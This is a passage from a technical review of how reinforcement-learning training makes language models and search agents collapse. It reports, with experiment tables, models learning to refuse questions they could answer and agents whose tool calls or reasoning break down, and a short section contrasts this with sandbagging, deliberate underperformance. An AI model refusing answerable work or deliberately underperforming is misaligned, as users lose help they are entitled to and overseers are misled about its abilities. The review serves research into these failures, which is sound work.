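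- Answering everything loses reward on average, so average accuracy is below the threshold.
- All questions share a signal of limited strength.
- Declining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition may be common. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark of factual knowledge, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch. But developers can choose easier training questions or a smaller penalty. In the simulation, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. Average accuracy on the mix of questions is 55%, and the collapse does not occur.

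The second condition is harder to justify for real language models. When the researchers removed the limit on the signal, the simulated model recovered and reached the ideal policy. The proof also requires separate parameters for deciding whether to answer and for producing the answer's content, whereas an ordinary Transformer uses the same parameters for both. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the mechanism operates in real models.

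### Testing the mechanism on Qwen models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, without a search tool, on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. Hard questions, which the model initially got right 15–35% of the time, made up 80% of the training set. The rest were questions it got right at least 90% of the time. They restricted the first token of each response to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. A refusal ended the response. They also used a training method that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, to rule out that division as the cause.

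In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easy questions outside the training set fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps, although it still got most of them right when made to answer. By step 8,000, the median was at most 0.00002.

In the most informative experiment, a control, the researchers repeated each run with the same random numbers but set the reward advantages for the hard questions to zero, leaving the KL penalty on those questions in place. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. The pressure to decline easy questions had therefore come from the rewards on hard ones.

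A single pair of runs with the 7-billion-parameter version gave a similar result. This model declined more often from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when the prompt allowed it to decline, compared with 91% when the prompt did not. It also nearly stopped answering within ten steps, and began again only after more than 6,000 steps. In the control, the probability of answering rose to 93% in the same ten steps.

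The 1.5B runs also support the claim about the KL penalty. At the end of the runs, the reward and KL gradients were practically zero on a fixed set of test prompts, while the reward gradient in a control run had a norm of 108. But the model stopped answering so quickly that the loss of the KL gradient probably explains why it didn't start answering again better than it explains why it stopped.

*Honesty Is a Race* provides independent evidence that training on one kind of question changes a model's behaviour on another. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter coding model judged whether Python functions were correct. It initially recognized 80% of the correct functions, but after 30 steps of training on buggy functions alone, it called every function buggy. In a separate logic task, the gradients indicated that an update on one class of problem would shift the model's verdicts on the other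 class about as much as its verdicts on the class it was trained on. Models can evidently learn to favour one verdict in general before they learn when it applies.

### Asking for confidence instead of abstention

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The reward is

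2 × correct + 1 − (correct − confidence)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 0.2, it earns 2.36 when right and 0.96 when wrong, or 1.24 on average. If it reports 0.9, it earns 2.99 or 0.19, for an average of 0.75. An accurate report therefore pays best.

The first term, which rewards correctness, keeps the model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. With the confidence score alone, a model with a 20% chance of being right would earn at most 0.84 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Any weight above 1 on correctness removes this advantage.

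Because the model always answers during training, every attempt provides information about its accuracy. In the simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard questions and a strong signal of which were hard, the trained system answered 44% of questions, close to the ideal 47%. The version that could decline during training answered none. The researchers also tested a confidence score that was flat below the threshold, so that low reports no longer affected the reward. The failure partly returned, which supports their view that it comes from regions where the model gets no learning signal.

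With the full reward, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% over 8,000 steps, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run. In these experiments, a small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Search agents that refuse almost everything

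Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied refusals in agents that search Wikipedia for up to 20 turns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions that require facts from several articles. In the prompt, they told the agent that it could reply "not enough information". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount between 0 and 0.8 for a refusal. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the probability of being correct is greater than the reward for refusing.

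Some runs started directly from the instruct model, and others started after supervised training on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the percentage of test questions the agent answered correctly and the percentage it refused, averaged over three datasets.

| Reward for refusing | From scratch: correct | From scratch: refused | Supervised start: correct | Supervised start: refused |
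|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 55.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 99.9 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 0 | 99.9 | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0 | 92.1 | 48.8 | 23.9 |
| 0.40 | – | – | 46.9 | 33.8 |
| 0.60 | – | – | 43.8 | 42.1 |
| 0.80 | – | – | 42.6 | 44.1 |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the agent should refuse only questions that it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Without that reward, the same model learned to answer almost half of the questions correctly. But when it was trained from scratch with the reward, it stopped answering altogether. The agent that began with supervised training still answered more than half of the questions when the reward for refusing was 0.80.

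Che and colleagues' account doesn't fully explain why an agent learns to refuse questions it can answer. Refusing every question would earn more reward than answering every question only if the agent's average accuracy were below 5%. The search agents were also trained without a KL penalty, so a weakening penalty can't have contributed. The way GRPO treats small rewards is a more likely cause.

### How GRPO turns a small reward into a large push

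Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question. Seven are wrong answers with a reward of 0, and one is a refusal with a reward of 0.05. The mean reward is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is 0.0165, so the refusal's advantage is (0.05 − 0.00625) ÷ 0.0165, or +2.65. If the refusal's reward were 1, its advantage would still be +2.65, the same as for a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. When all the other attempts are wrong, the size of the refusal's reward doesn't affect its advantage.

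A refusal's advantage becomes negative when the group contains a single correct answer. In a group with one correct answer, one refusal with a reward of 0.05 and six wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is −0.25. Training therefore reinforces refusals in groups where every attempt to answer fails.

Such groups are common early in training. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, answering gets twice as much reward on average as refusing. But in a group of eight with one refusal, all seven answers fail 48% of the time, and the refusal's advantage averages about +1.1 over all possible outcomes. In groups of this size, GRPO favours a rare refusal whenever accuracy is below about 24%, although the reward was meant to favour refusing only below 5%. In groups of 16, the size Zhang and colleagues used, the threshold is about 16%.

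Once an agent refuses most questions, learning to answer again is even harder. Che and colleagues show that when a group contains a single answer among refusals, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the scoring rule. Answering then becomes more likely only if the model is right more than half the time. The same arithmetic applies to the search agents, so a reward designed to discourage answering when accuracy is below 5% ends up discouraging it below 50%, and an agent that starts from scratch could be well below that.

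With a penalty of 4.5, this distortion has the opposite effect on some questions. The penalty is meant to make the agent answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. When that chance is between 50% and 82%, GRPO discourages answers while they are common but encourages them once they are rare. The two effects balance when roughly one attempt per group is an answer, so the share of refusals on these questions depends on the group size, which is unrelated to how serious an error is.

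When an agent answers only once per 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only refusals, so their rewards have zero variance. DAPO discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full. This makes each training step more effective but requires many more attempts. For the same number of attempts, the filter doesn't change the expected effect of the rewards, so if they favour refusal, it can't make them favour answering.

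These calculations could explain why the supervised start made such a difference. After supervised training alone, the search agent got 53% of test questions right, so groups without a correct answer should have been much rarer. But the calculations leave out the separate rewards Zhang and colleagues gave for citing the right passages, and supervised training also changes how the model searches. Training from scratch without dividing by the standard deviation would be a good test of this explanation.

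### Training on unanswerable questions

Another way to teach abstention is to include questions that have no answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards:

| Unanswerable questions in training | From scratch: correct | From scratch: refused | Supervised start: correct | Supervised start: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
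| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

When trained from scratch, the agent carried refusals over from the unanswerable questions to the test questions. It learned a strong general tendency to refuse, but also something about which questions to avoid. The agent trained with 30% unanswerable questions refused 52.2% of the test questions and answered 30.5% correctly. If the agent trained without unanswerable questions had refused the same share at random, it would have answered only about 23% correctly.

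When supervised training came before reinforcement learning, the agent almost never refused, even when 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears in some of the sampled attempts, and the supervised examples were all successful searches. This may have protected the agent from refusing too often, but it also left few useful refusals to learn from. Adding refusals to the supervised examples helped only a little. Supervised training alone produced refusal rates of 11–13%, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples.

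### A reward that changes with the question

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), which sets a different refusal reward for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention gets the question right, and treat any success rate below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for refusing is

1 − (success rate)^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes refusing less attractive. At γ = 0.2, a refusal earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.21 at 30%, and 0.02 at 90%. Answering pays above a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% at γ = 1.

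A second part adjusts the reward when the agent refuses more or less often than its measured success rates predict. Suppose the expected refusal rate is 25%. If the agent refuses 62.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 100%, the reward for refusing moves halfway towards −1. A refusal normally worth 0.21 then earns −0.39, less than a wrong answer earns. If the agent refuses too rarely, the reward rises towards 1. The system smooths these changes so it doesn't react to random variation between batches.

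| Training | From scratch: correct | From scratch: refused | Supervised start: correct | Supervised start: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 32.2% | 36.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| γ = 0.5 | 38.1% | 39.5% | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 19.2% |
| γ = 0.125 | 48.7% | 10.4% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| No reward for refusing | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |

None of these runs ended in near-total refusal. With a supervised start and γ = 0.2, the agent's refusal rate was 18 percentage points higher than without a refusal reward, while its rate of correct answers was only 2.3 points lower. Most of the extra refusals therefore replaced answers that would have been wrong. A fixed refusal reward of 0.20 was less selective, raising the refusal rate by 22.7 points and lowering the rate of correct answers by 6.4 points.

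The correction has to take effect while the agent still gives some answers, because a group containing only refusals has zero reward variance, even if each refusal earns −1. The published training curves cover only 90 steps with one model. Refusal rates levelled off within those steps, at different values for different settings of γ, but the curves are too short to reveal a later decline in coverage.

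### When accuracy rises in time

The same penalty can have quite different results in a model that is still improving. *Honesty Is a Race* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, with a prompt that invited it to write "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. Before training, 70.1% of its answers to the training problems were correct, so by the usual rule, answering should pay at penalties below 2.34. The study tested penalties on both sides of that value:

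| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Runs | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model initially lost reward on average by answering. But within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered rose above the 75% needed to break even, and it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.38, its accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed. Answers had almost disappeared from the training samples by step 50 in one run and step 80 in the other.

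While accuracy is below the threshold, each update makes the model less likely to answer, but the answers it still gives provide practice. The model recovers if its accuracy passes the threshold while it still answers fairly often. If it stops answering first, it gets no more practice and can't improve.

The rise in accuracy on answered problems is unlikely to come mainly from the model declining problems it finds hard, since accuracy rose to about 79% in both runs with the lowest penalty, where the model declined almost nothing.

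A logic task in the same study shows directly that improvement decides the outcome, which the abstention experiments do not. The model could claim without proof that a statement followed from a set of rules and receive a fixed reward. Or it could try to show that the statement did not follow, and receive a higher reward if a checker accepted the demonstration. The safe option here was to bluff rather than refuse. In a control called the lottery, attempts received the higher reward at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Attempts therefore earned the same average reward as in the original task at first, but getting better at them did not increase it.

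Just below the threshold, all four models trained with the checker drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68–85% of the relevant problems, while all four trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine models with the lottery collapsed, while five with the checker recovered and two had unclear outcomes.

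*Honesty Is a Race* suggests starting with a lenient reward and making it stricter once the model has improved. In a harder version of the logic task, three runs that followed this schedule never fell below 67% honest verdicts. Three runs with the strict reward from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it once the model's accuracy exceeds the threshold set by the larger penalty. The paper did not test this, but it describes a related approach, KARL (Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lets the model explore before calibrating abstention. Gao and colleagues had found that a fixed abstention reward locked in excessive refusals early in training.

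These results are compatible with those of Che and colleagues. The mathematics model had to improve from about 70% to 75% on problems where practice helps. The factual model started at 15–35% on most of its questions and had to reach 82%, with no search tool to find facts it didn't know. A search agent is between these two cases, because it can learn to find better evidence, but only while it keeps searching and answering.

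### When abstention training works

A model can learn to decline mostly the problems it is weak on, even when errors carry a substantial penalty. In the mathematics run with a penalty of 2.93, the model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, but only 1% of the rest.

Che and colleagues discuss two other methods, TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) and TIAR (Pan and colleagues, 2026), that reduced invented answers without runaway refusal. Both used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%. GRPO's distortion also moves the threshold to 50%, so it does no harm at that penalty. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering scored higher on average than refusing, especially when the model had retrieved documents. This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but it is not a direct test of why those methods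 worked.

Excessive refusal can also be temporary. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Mohamadi et al., 2025), a model abstained too often and then recovered under one penalty, but under a harsher penalty it permanently refused everything. This pattern fits the race explanation, although nobody has run the lottery control for abstention.

### Do models start refusing without being invited to?

Most of these experiments made refusal an obvious option. The prompts for the search and mathematics models included a phrase for declining, and the factual model had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. But offering the option did not lead to collapse by itself. When refusals earned nothing and every training question had an answer, the search agents refused at most 1.7% of test questions. With the smallest penalty, the mathematics model declined 1–3% of problems, compared with 2% before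 training.

Training with ordinary rewards for correct answers can make models less likely to refuse. *Honesty Is a Race* cites *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which found that such training reduced refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding unanswerable problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on those, restored the refusals.

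None of these studies documents a model that began writing refusals when neither its prompt nor its reward encouraged them. The closest cases are agents that stopped working without giving a reason, such as the coding agent that learned to end after one turn. Rewards can also favour refusal by accident. Dou's search agent lost 2 points for a badly formatted answer but would have earned about 0 for reading some evidence and then giving a well-formatted "not enough information". It still ended up writing random fragments. Even when refusing would earn more than failing, training can reinforce a refusal only after the model produces one in its own attempts.

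## Does the ability survive, and do the failures follow one sequence?

A model that refuses a question or sends an empty tool call may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it. A score of zero is consistent with both. If the model still has the ability, a different prompt or tool format may be enough to get the model to use it, but if the ability is lost, the model needs retraining or a return to an earlier checkpoint.

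A forced-answer test removes the option to decline and counts how many answers are right. A score too high to come from guessing is direct evidence of knowledge. For a search agent, however, the test shows only whether the model can answer from memory or from passages already in its context, not whether it can still find those passages.

Changing the format of tool calls bypasses damage to particular control tokens. If the score recovers, the damage was at least partly specific to the old format. If the score stays low, the model may be bad at the new format, so the model from before reinforcement learning must be tested on it too.

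Repeated sampling can reveal rare successes. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. But a success can also be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

If a model recovers quickly after a small intervention, such as training on a few correct examples, that suggests it kept most of the skill. But a model can also relearn quickly from related knowledge, so an untrained model should be given the same examples as a comparison. Failure to recover is harder to interpret, because further reinforcement learning can't help a model whose attempts all earn the same reward, even if it still has the skill.

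### Forced answers from a model that refuses

The clearest evidence of hidden ability comes from Che and colleagues' factual question-answering models, which stopped answering easy questions because of the penalties on hard ones. The first token of each response determined whether the model answered, so the researchers fixed that token to force 256 answers to each of 500 easy questions outside the training set.

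At step 10, the median probability of answering was already 0.008 or less in the three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but forced accuracy was still 95–97%. It stayed at 94–97% at the later checks.

An average can hide losses on individual questions, so Che and colleagues also checked each question. A question passed if they could be 95% confident that the model's forced accuracy on it was above 82%, the level above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing. This takes roughly 220 correct answers out of 256. At step 10, between 486 and 498 of the 500 questions passed, depending on the run. At every later main checkpoint through the end of training, between 432 and 461 passed. Average forced accuracy was lowest at the last checkpoint, at 93.9%. The model may therefore have lost a little knowledge over 8,000 steps, but far too little to explain why it stopped answering.

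Lenient grading doesn't explain the result either. In a manual check of 3,600 graded answers, the automatic grader rarely accepted wrong answers and more often rejected right ones.

Repeated sampling would almost certainly have missed this knowledge. The final median probability of answering was 0.00002 or less. At that probability, 256 ordinary attempts would have at most a 0.5% chance of producing even one answer.

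The test is convincing partly because the set-up was simple, with short questions, no tools, and a single token separating answering from refusing. An agent that has refused for thousands of steps might still recall facts but no longer be able to plan a search. Forcing an answer may also be harder when a model writes its refusals as ordinary sentences, because there is no single token to override.

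### A recovery after 6,000 steps

In the single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the model eventually started answering again without any intervention. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, began to recover between the checks at steps 6,310 and 7,943, and ended at 1.0. The final average was only 0.65, so the model still declined many of these questions.

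The model had almost no practice answering the typical easy question during those 6,000 steps, so when it recovered, it was probably using knowledge it had kept. Some relearning is possible, because up to 1,600 steps passed between the two checks. None of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs recovered within 8,000 steps, and a developer who saw no answers for 6,000 steps would probably have stopped the larger run too.

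### Tool calls in a different format

Hao and colleagues claim in their abstract that "the underlying tool-use capability remains intact" after structural collapse. As evidence, they report Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's results on ACEBench in Qwen's usual tool-call format and in the benchmark's own. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the untrained model and by the one that collapsed under GRPO alone.

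| ACEBench category | Qwen format: untrained | Qwen format: collapsed | ACEBench format: untrained | ACEBench format: collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single function | 52 | 0 | 46 | 43 |
| Switch | 32 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Adjust | 40 | 0 | 38 | 32 |
| Multi-turn | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31.6 | 0 | 26.0 | 24.75 |

The collapsed model scored zero in every category in the usual format but came within 1.25 points of the untrained model in ACEBench's format. A second collapsed model, trained with hints, also averaged 0% in the usual format but 22.5% in ACEBench's. The damage therefore depends on the context, since in ACEBench's format the model could still write a usable tool call before ending its message.

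However, the test doesn't show that multi-step ability survived. The untrained model also scored 0% on the multi-turn category in ACEBench's format, so training could not have lowered that score. The training was supposed to teach multi-step tool use, and the untrained model had very little of that skill. The collapsed model kept an ability to make simple tool calls that it had before reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the study, Hao and colleagues say more cautiously that the ability "is not fully lost", which fits these results better.

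### Evidence of real loss

One of Hao and colleagues' other models may have lost some ability without collapsing. Imitation training followed by GRPO improved Qwen2.5 on BFCL-V3, but the model then averaged 6.5% on ACEBench in Qwen's usual format, compared with 24.1% after imitation training alone and 31.6% before either. It had trained on that format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the drop. The model had become much worse at using unfamiliar tools, although another change to the prompt might still recover part of that skill.

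The mathematics agent in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* may also have lost some ability. It became less accurate though it used Python about as often as before, so neither refusals nor missing tool calls can explain the decline. It may have become worse at writing code, at mathematics, or at both. Testing the late checkpoint on the same problems without Python would help to separate these explanations.

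The most persistent collapses appear in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld and predicted at each step what they would observe next. A successful attempt earned a reward of 10. The prediction reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next, so it could total at most 0.1 over an attempt.

Whenever every attempt in a group failed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified that small reward until it dominated. The agents drifted towards situations they could predict almost perfectly, and their success rate fell to about zero. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth made no difference. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but none of the changes Wang tried restored an agent that had already collapsed.

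This is strong evidence that the collapse was hard to reverse, but weak evidence that the agents had forgotten how to do the tasks, because training can't reinforce a skill that an agent never uses. A better test would be to show the agent a few correct solutions or start it one step from the end of a task.

A coding agent described by Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, falls between hidden ability and real loss. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to fix problems in software repositories, and the run collapsed within 29 steps. The average attempt shrank from 18.9 turns to about one, and the reward on problems outside the training set fell from 0.230 to 0.014. In a typical late attempt, the agent wrote shell commands, apparently for execution, as code blocks in ordinary text instead of as tool calls, so none of them ran.

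The agent could evidently still write commands. Extracting and running them would show whether they were good, but even good commands wouldn't prove that the agent could still fix software. That also requires reading each command's output and deciding what to do next, and the agent now stopped after one turn.

### Hidden ability does not imply intent

Some AI systems might deliberately perform below their ability, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Training collapse can also make a model perform below its ability, but without any intention to hide that ability.

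Che and colleagues used control runs to trace the refusals to the rewards on hard questions. The model also refused easy questions, which lowered its reward. At 95% accuracy and a penalty of 4.5 for errors, answering an easy question earns 0.725 on average, while refusing earns nothing, so a model strategically maximizing its reward would have answered.

Hao and colleagues' collapsed model had no apparent reason to hide its ability in one tool format and reveal it in another. A more direct sign of deliberate underperformance would be lower scores specifically when the model has a reason to score low, for example when the prompt says that a high score will lead to retraining. A forced-answer test can't show this because it measures whether the model can answer, not why it declined.

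### Do filler, failed calls and refusals come in that order?

In one possible sequence of collapse, an agent's reasoning turns into filler, then its tool calls fail, and finally it refuses to answer. Testing this requires tracking all three symptoms in a single run. The table shows what several studies reported within one run or one set of similar runs. A dash means the results discussed here include no measurement of that symptom.

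| Study and model | Filler or nonsense | Tool calls | Refusals | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues, QwQ-32B | Odd openings, then junk | The system ran the code automatically | – | Junk began in the last turn and spread to earlier ones |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pieces of markup in replies | Empty calls | – | Stray markup, then empty calls |
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Random words in the first turn | Share of valid searches almost constant before collapse | – | Correct responses became less likely, then random words appeared, then full collapse |
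| Dou, Qwen2.5-3B | Random fragments by step 150 | 96% of attempts retrieved evidence at step 100, none at step 150 | – | Answers went missing first, while the agent still searched |
| *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, Qwen2.5-3B | – | More calls failed when run | – | Accuracy and successful calls declined over the same period |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Higher entropy and longer turns | Nearly disappeared | – | These changes overlapped |
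| Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | No tools | Nearly total within ten steps | Refusals appeared almost at once |

No known published run, including these, shows all three symptoms. Hao and colleagues' run most closely matches the first two stages, but its early text contained misplaced tool markup, not generic reasoning. This markup looks more like the beginning of the tool-call failure than a separate stage before it.

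Other results go against the proposed order. Dou's agent stopped giving answers while it could still search, and the nonsense became obvious only later. Refusals can also start without a long earlier decline, as they did in Che and colleagues' model. Template collapse can leave the output format almost perfect, so generic reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to broken tool calls.

A successful run by Du and colleagues shows that repetition and tool-call errors can move in opposite directions. As they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share of test attempts that used up their budget repeating a pattern rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, while malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% to 0.15% of all calls. The share of problems solved rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. The repetition figures come from simple rules that can misclassify attempts.

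### Why separate runs don't make stages

These runs could be arranged from mild to severe even if no model ever went through that sequence. The design of each experiment also limited which symptoms could appear. Che and colleagues' model had no tools, so its tool calls couldn't fail, and Kevin's training gave the model no reward for declining. The runs can't be aligned by step number either, because steps can differ greatly in how much data they use and how much they change the model.

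In RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues note that researchers have no uniform definition for this family of failures. They list signs from earlier work, including later turns that become "more mechanical or more conservative". A conservative turn might be a refusal, but it could also be a cautious search or a safe move in a game.

The order of events within one attempt is separate from the order of stages in training. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined agents during testing. One agent, Model F, made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and this repetition often seemed to come just before it gave up. In another example, an agent decided to give up and then got stuck repeating that decision. Both patterns can occur in a model whose weights are not changing, so they don't show which problem develops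 first in training.

Failed tool calls could still lead to refusals in some agents. If a search agent's queries stop working, it has no evidence, and "not enough information" may be the best available reply. If declining is rewarded, training could reinforce that reply until the agent gives it even when a search would work. This could happen only while the agent can still write a coherent refusal, so an agent whose output has already broken down into random fragments would be unlikely to learn to refuse this way.

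## Which measurements warn of collapse, and what should a report record?

An agent can stop answering while its tool calls still work, or its tool calls can start failing while its average reward barely changes. Developers therefore need to measure each failure separately, rather than rely on average reward or a single early symptom to warn of all of them.

### Why average reward is a poor alarm

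Average reward is often a late warning of collapse. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, it kept rising for about 60 steps while the probability of correct responses was already falling. Wang's larger household agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also improved for a while before their success rate fell to about zero.

Reward can also hold steady or rise while the model gets worse. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) documents failures from his own training runs on a few graphics processors. In one run, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He also mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

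A sudden drop in reward can be a false alarm. In one run, Du and colleagues saw the reward on held-out coding tasks fall from 0.556 to 0.150, but faulty task set-up had stopped all but 60 of the 172 attempts from reaching the program that checks solutions. If the other 112 were scored as 0, the 60 averaged about 0.43.

### Why entropy has no single danger level

Entropy moves in different directions in different failures. It fell in the Echo Trap, though it also swung erratically in some runs. It rose slowly and then sharply before the collapses that Deng and colleagues attribute to lazy likelihood displacement. In template collapse it stayed high, because the model kept varying its wording. An alarm for high entropy would therefore miss the Echo Trap, and an alarm for low entropy would miss the other two failures.

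Even on a single task, the entropy ranges of runs that collapse and runs that don't can overlap. Wang and colleagues compared ways of filtering training data on Sokoban and recorded each run's entropy at the step where it performed best. Among the 12 distinct runs, entropy ranged from 1.65 to 4.18 in the five that collapsed at some point and from 1.28 to 5.31 in the seven that didn't.

Verma suggests a warning when entropy per token stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, but he doesn't recommend stopping a run for that alone, because some of his runs kept improving at low entropy. His automatic monitor stops a run only if entropy is low, rewards within groups hardly vary, and held-out performance has stopped improving. The exceptions are failures such as an invalid number in the calculation, for which the monitor stops the run immediately.

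*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, uses a similar rule. It counts a run as collapsed only if a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. Its agents can take more than 75 turns, so an agent that becomes too certain early in an attempt can follow one line of inquiry for the whole search.

Joint conditions like these reduce false alarms, but they can miss an agent that learns to refuse, because its reward may keep rising instead of reaching a plateau. A held-out test doesn't help either if it uses the same scoring rule as training.

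### Measuring whether reasoning depends on the question

To detect template collapse, a developer needs to know whether the reasoning changes when the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues separate this from the variety within each prompt, which entropy measures, with an identity from information theory:

total variety of reasoning = dependence on the prompt + variety within each prompt

The dependence on the prompt is the mutual information between prompt and reasoning. Nobody can calculate it exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it from the attempts in a training batch:

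1. Take several prompts and several pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for each one.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each piece after its own prompt, and after every other prompt in the batch.
3. For each piece, pick the prompt that makes it most probable. Retrieval accuracy is the share of pieces for which this is the right prompt. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is 12.5% with eight prompts and 1.6% with 64.
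4. For a finer score, compare each piece's probability after its own prompt with its average probability across all the prompts. The score is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, divided by the number of tokens.
5. Average this score over all pieces, scale it by how much the probabilities usually vary, and smooth it over training steps.

Suppose a batch has four prompts. A ten-token piece of reasoning about the architect of the Sydney Opera House has a log-probability of −10 after its own prompt and −20 after each of the other three. The logarithm of its average probability across the four prompts is −11.39, which is 1.39 lower than −10. Dividing 1.39 by ten tokens gives a score of 0.139 per token. A stock sentence with a log-probability of −12 after every prompt scores zero.

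The finer score depends on length. The difference for a whole piece, before it is divided by the number of tokens, can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of prompts, which is 1.39 for four. A ten-token piece can score at most 0.139 per token, and a 100-token piece at most 0.014. Reasoning often gets shorter as it gets worse, which could raise this score and mask some of the degradation. The maximum retrieval accuracy doesn't depend on length, so it makes sense to track both.

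The measure needs no second model, because the policy itself supplies the probabilities. But the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of prompts. Eight prompts with 16 attempts each give 128 pieces of reasoning, and scoring each piece against all eight prompts takes 1,024 calculations.

Wang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to check how well the measure tracks performance across runs with different amounts of filtering, KL penalty and entropy bonus. This correlation is +1 if two measures rank the runs identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. One version of the finer score, which samples reasoning from all turns, had a correlation of +0.39 with the success rate. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

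This favours mutual information, but the correlation of +0.39 is modest, and the comparison of filters on Sokoban doesn't reproduce it. The run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, never exceeded a 16% success rate and collapsed at some point. The most successful run reached 45% with a retrieval accuracy of 0.36, the lowest of all. Across the 12 runs, the Spearman correlation with peak success is about −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and −0.04 for entropy, both effectively zero for so few runs.

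Those readings come from each run's best step, so they can't show whether the measure falls before the success rate does, as it did in the training curves. A drop within one run is therefore more informative than a comparison between runs. A model could also score high without reasoning well, because copying the question into its reasoning would make that reasoning easy to match to the right prompt.

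### What each measurement can detect

The table includes results from earlier studies of collapse. Most of these studies were not designed to test alarms, so the lead times come from only one or a few runs.

| Measurement | What it can detect | Evidence of advance warning | False alarms and blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variation within groups | Echo Trap, template collapse | In the RAGEN experiments, it fell 50 steps before reward collapsed on Frozen Lake, but not ahead of the collapse on Sokoban | Also falls when a model masters its task |
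| Share of zero-variance groups | Attempts that all fail or all refuse | Reached 100% in Chen and colleagues' coding run only when the agent had stopped solving problems | Rose from 44.7% to 51.4% in a successful run by Du and colleagues |
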